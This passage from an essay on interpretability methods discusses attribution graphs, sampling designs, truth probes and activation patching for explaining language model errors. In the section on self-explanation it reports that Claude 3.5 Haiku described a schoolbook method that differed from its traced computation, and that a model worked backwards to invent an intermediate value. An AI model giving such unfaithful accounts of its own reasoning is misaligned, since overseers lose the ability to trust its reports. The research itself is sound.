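Lindsey and colleagues used a more ambitious method, the attribution graph, which maps how features influence each other and the answer. It relies on a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million features, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original that needs testing. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that worked, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computed.

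The published cases show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. One graph of a question about energy therefore cannot explain a model's errors in the energy domain, and neither can ten graphs that researchers chose because they were easy to read.

A claim about the whole domain would require a sample:

1. The evaluator defines the questions that count as energy questions, including the countries, years and types of knowledge.
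2. They draw questions at random from each type and ask them in several wordings.
3. Before looking at any graph, they write down what would count as a recall failure, a faulty calculation or another kind of error.
4. They trace every wrong answer in the sample, along with some right ones, because a mechanism that is equally common in right answers is unlikely to explain the errors.
5. They report how many answers they could not explain.

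The unexplained errors could dominate the result. Suppose a model gets 120 of 400 energy questions wrong, and the graphs explain 30 of these errors. If 18 of the 30 are recall failures, that is 60% of the explained errors. But all or none of the other 90 could be recall failures, so the true share among the 120 errors could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The explained errors are unlikely to be representative, since simple mechanisms are presumably easier to trace than complicated ones.

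The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, and checking it can take longer. At that rate, a first look at all 120 errors would take 120 to 240 hours.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model why it gave a wrong answer would be much quicker than tracing the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its own answer with the mechanism they had traced. Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. The graph of its computation showed two parallel pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The two results were combined to give 95.

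When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

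The experiment covered only one sum, which the model answered correctly, so it does not show how often models explain their factual errors incorrectly. But it does show that a fluent, plausible explanation can differ from the mechanism that produced the answer. In another case, the model worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it, so written reasoning can mislead even when it comes before the answer.

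A model's explanation of its error can still suggest something to test. If the explanation is that the model confused the Varn station's 2018 capacity with its 2022 capacity, the evaluator can look up both figures and repeat the question for each year. The records and the new answers are then the evidence, so it matters little whether the model had access to the cause of its mistake.

### Closed models and disputed scores

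Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because the company owns it. Outsiders have no access to a closed model's activations, so they can only run behavioural tests on it. They could study an open model instead and assume that the closed one works similarly, but this is risky because even open models differ a great deal. In Haller and colleagues' comparison of model families, the decline on unfamiliar text was very slight for Gemma 3 4B (slope −0.07) but steep for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53). Researchers can use a mechanism found in an open model to choose a behavioural test for a closed one, but the evidence about the closed model comes from the test result.

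Better access would not resolve disputes over governance scores. Researchers need statements labeled true or false to train a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with these labels, which is reasonable for facts such as the location of Paris. Suppose one institution rates a country's AI governance at 70 out of 100, and another rates it at 45 because it gives more weight to enforcement. A probe trained on the first institution's labels could learn to classify "This country governs AI well" as true, while one trained on the second's could learn to classify it as false. Both probes might be accurate by their own labels without showing which institution is right.

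Ying and colleagues' success with ethical statements does not change this, because they used behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as giving a jury correct information, and so there was little disagreement about the labels. Internal tests could still show which considerations influence a model's governance scores. For instance, they could show whether a country's wealth affects its score when the facts about its laws stay the same, but whether wealth should affect the score depends on what the index is meant to measure.

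### Claims that these methods can support

Interpretability is most convincing when researchers use it to make a specific prediction about one answer and then test that prediction. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. If so, replacing the features for Texas with those for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the mechanism.

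With an open model, outside researchers can run the same kind of test on a factual error, such as the one about the Varn station. Suppose copying layer 18 activations from the article run changes the answer from 480 to 620 MW for 17 of 20 wordings of the question, while copying from an article about another station never does. They could then reasonably claim that this model has stored the new capacity, that the figure is available by layer 18 when the model completes the article, and that the model usually fails to retrieve it when asked directly. To say the same about power stations in general, they would have to repeat the test on a random sample of stations.
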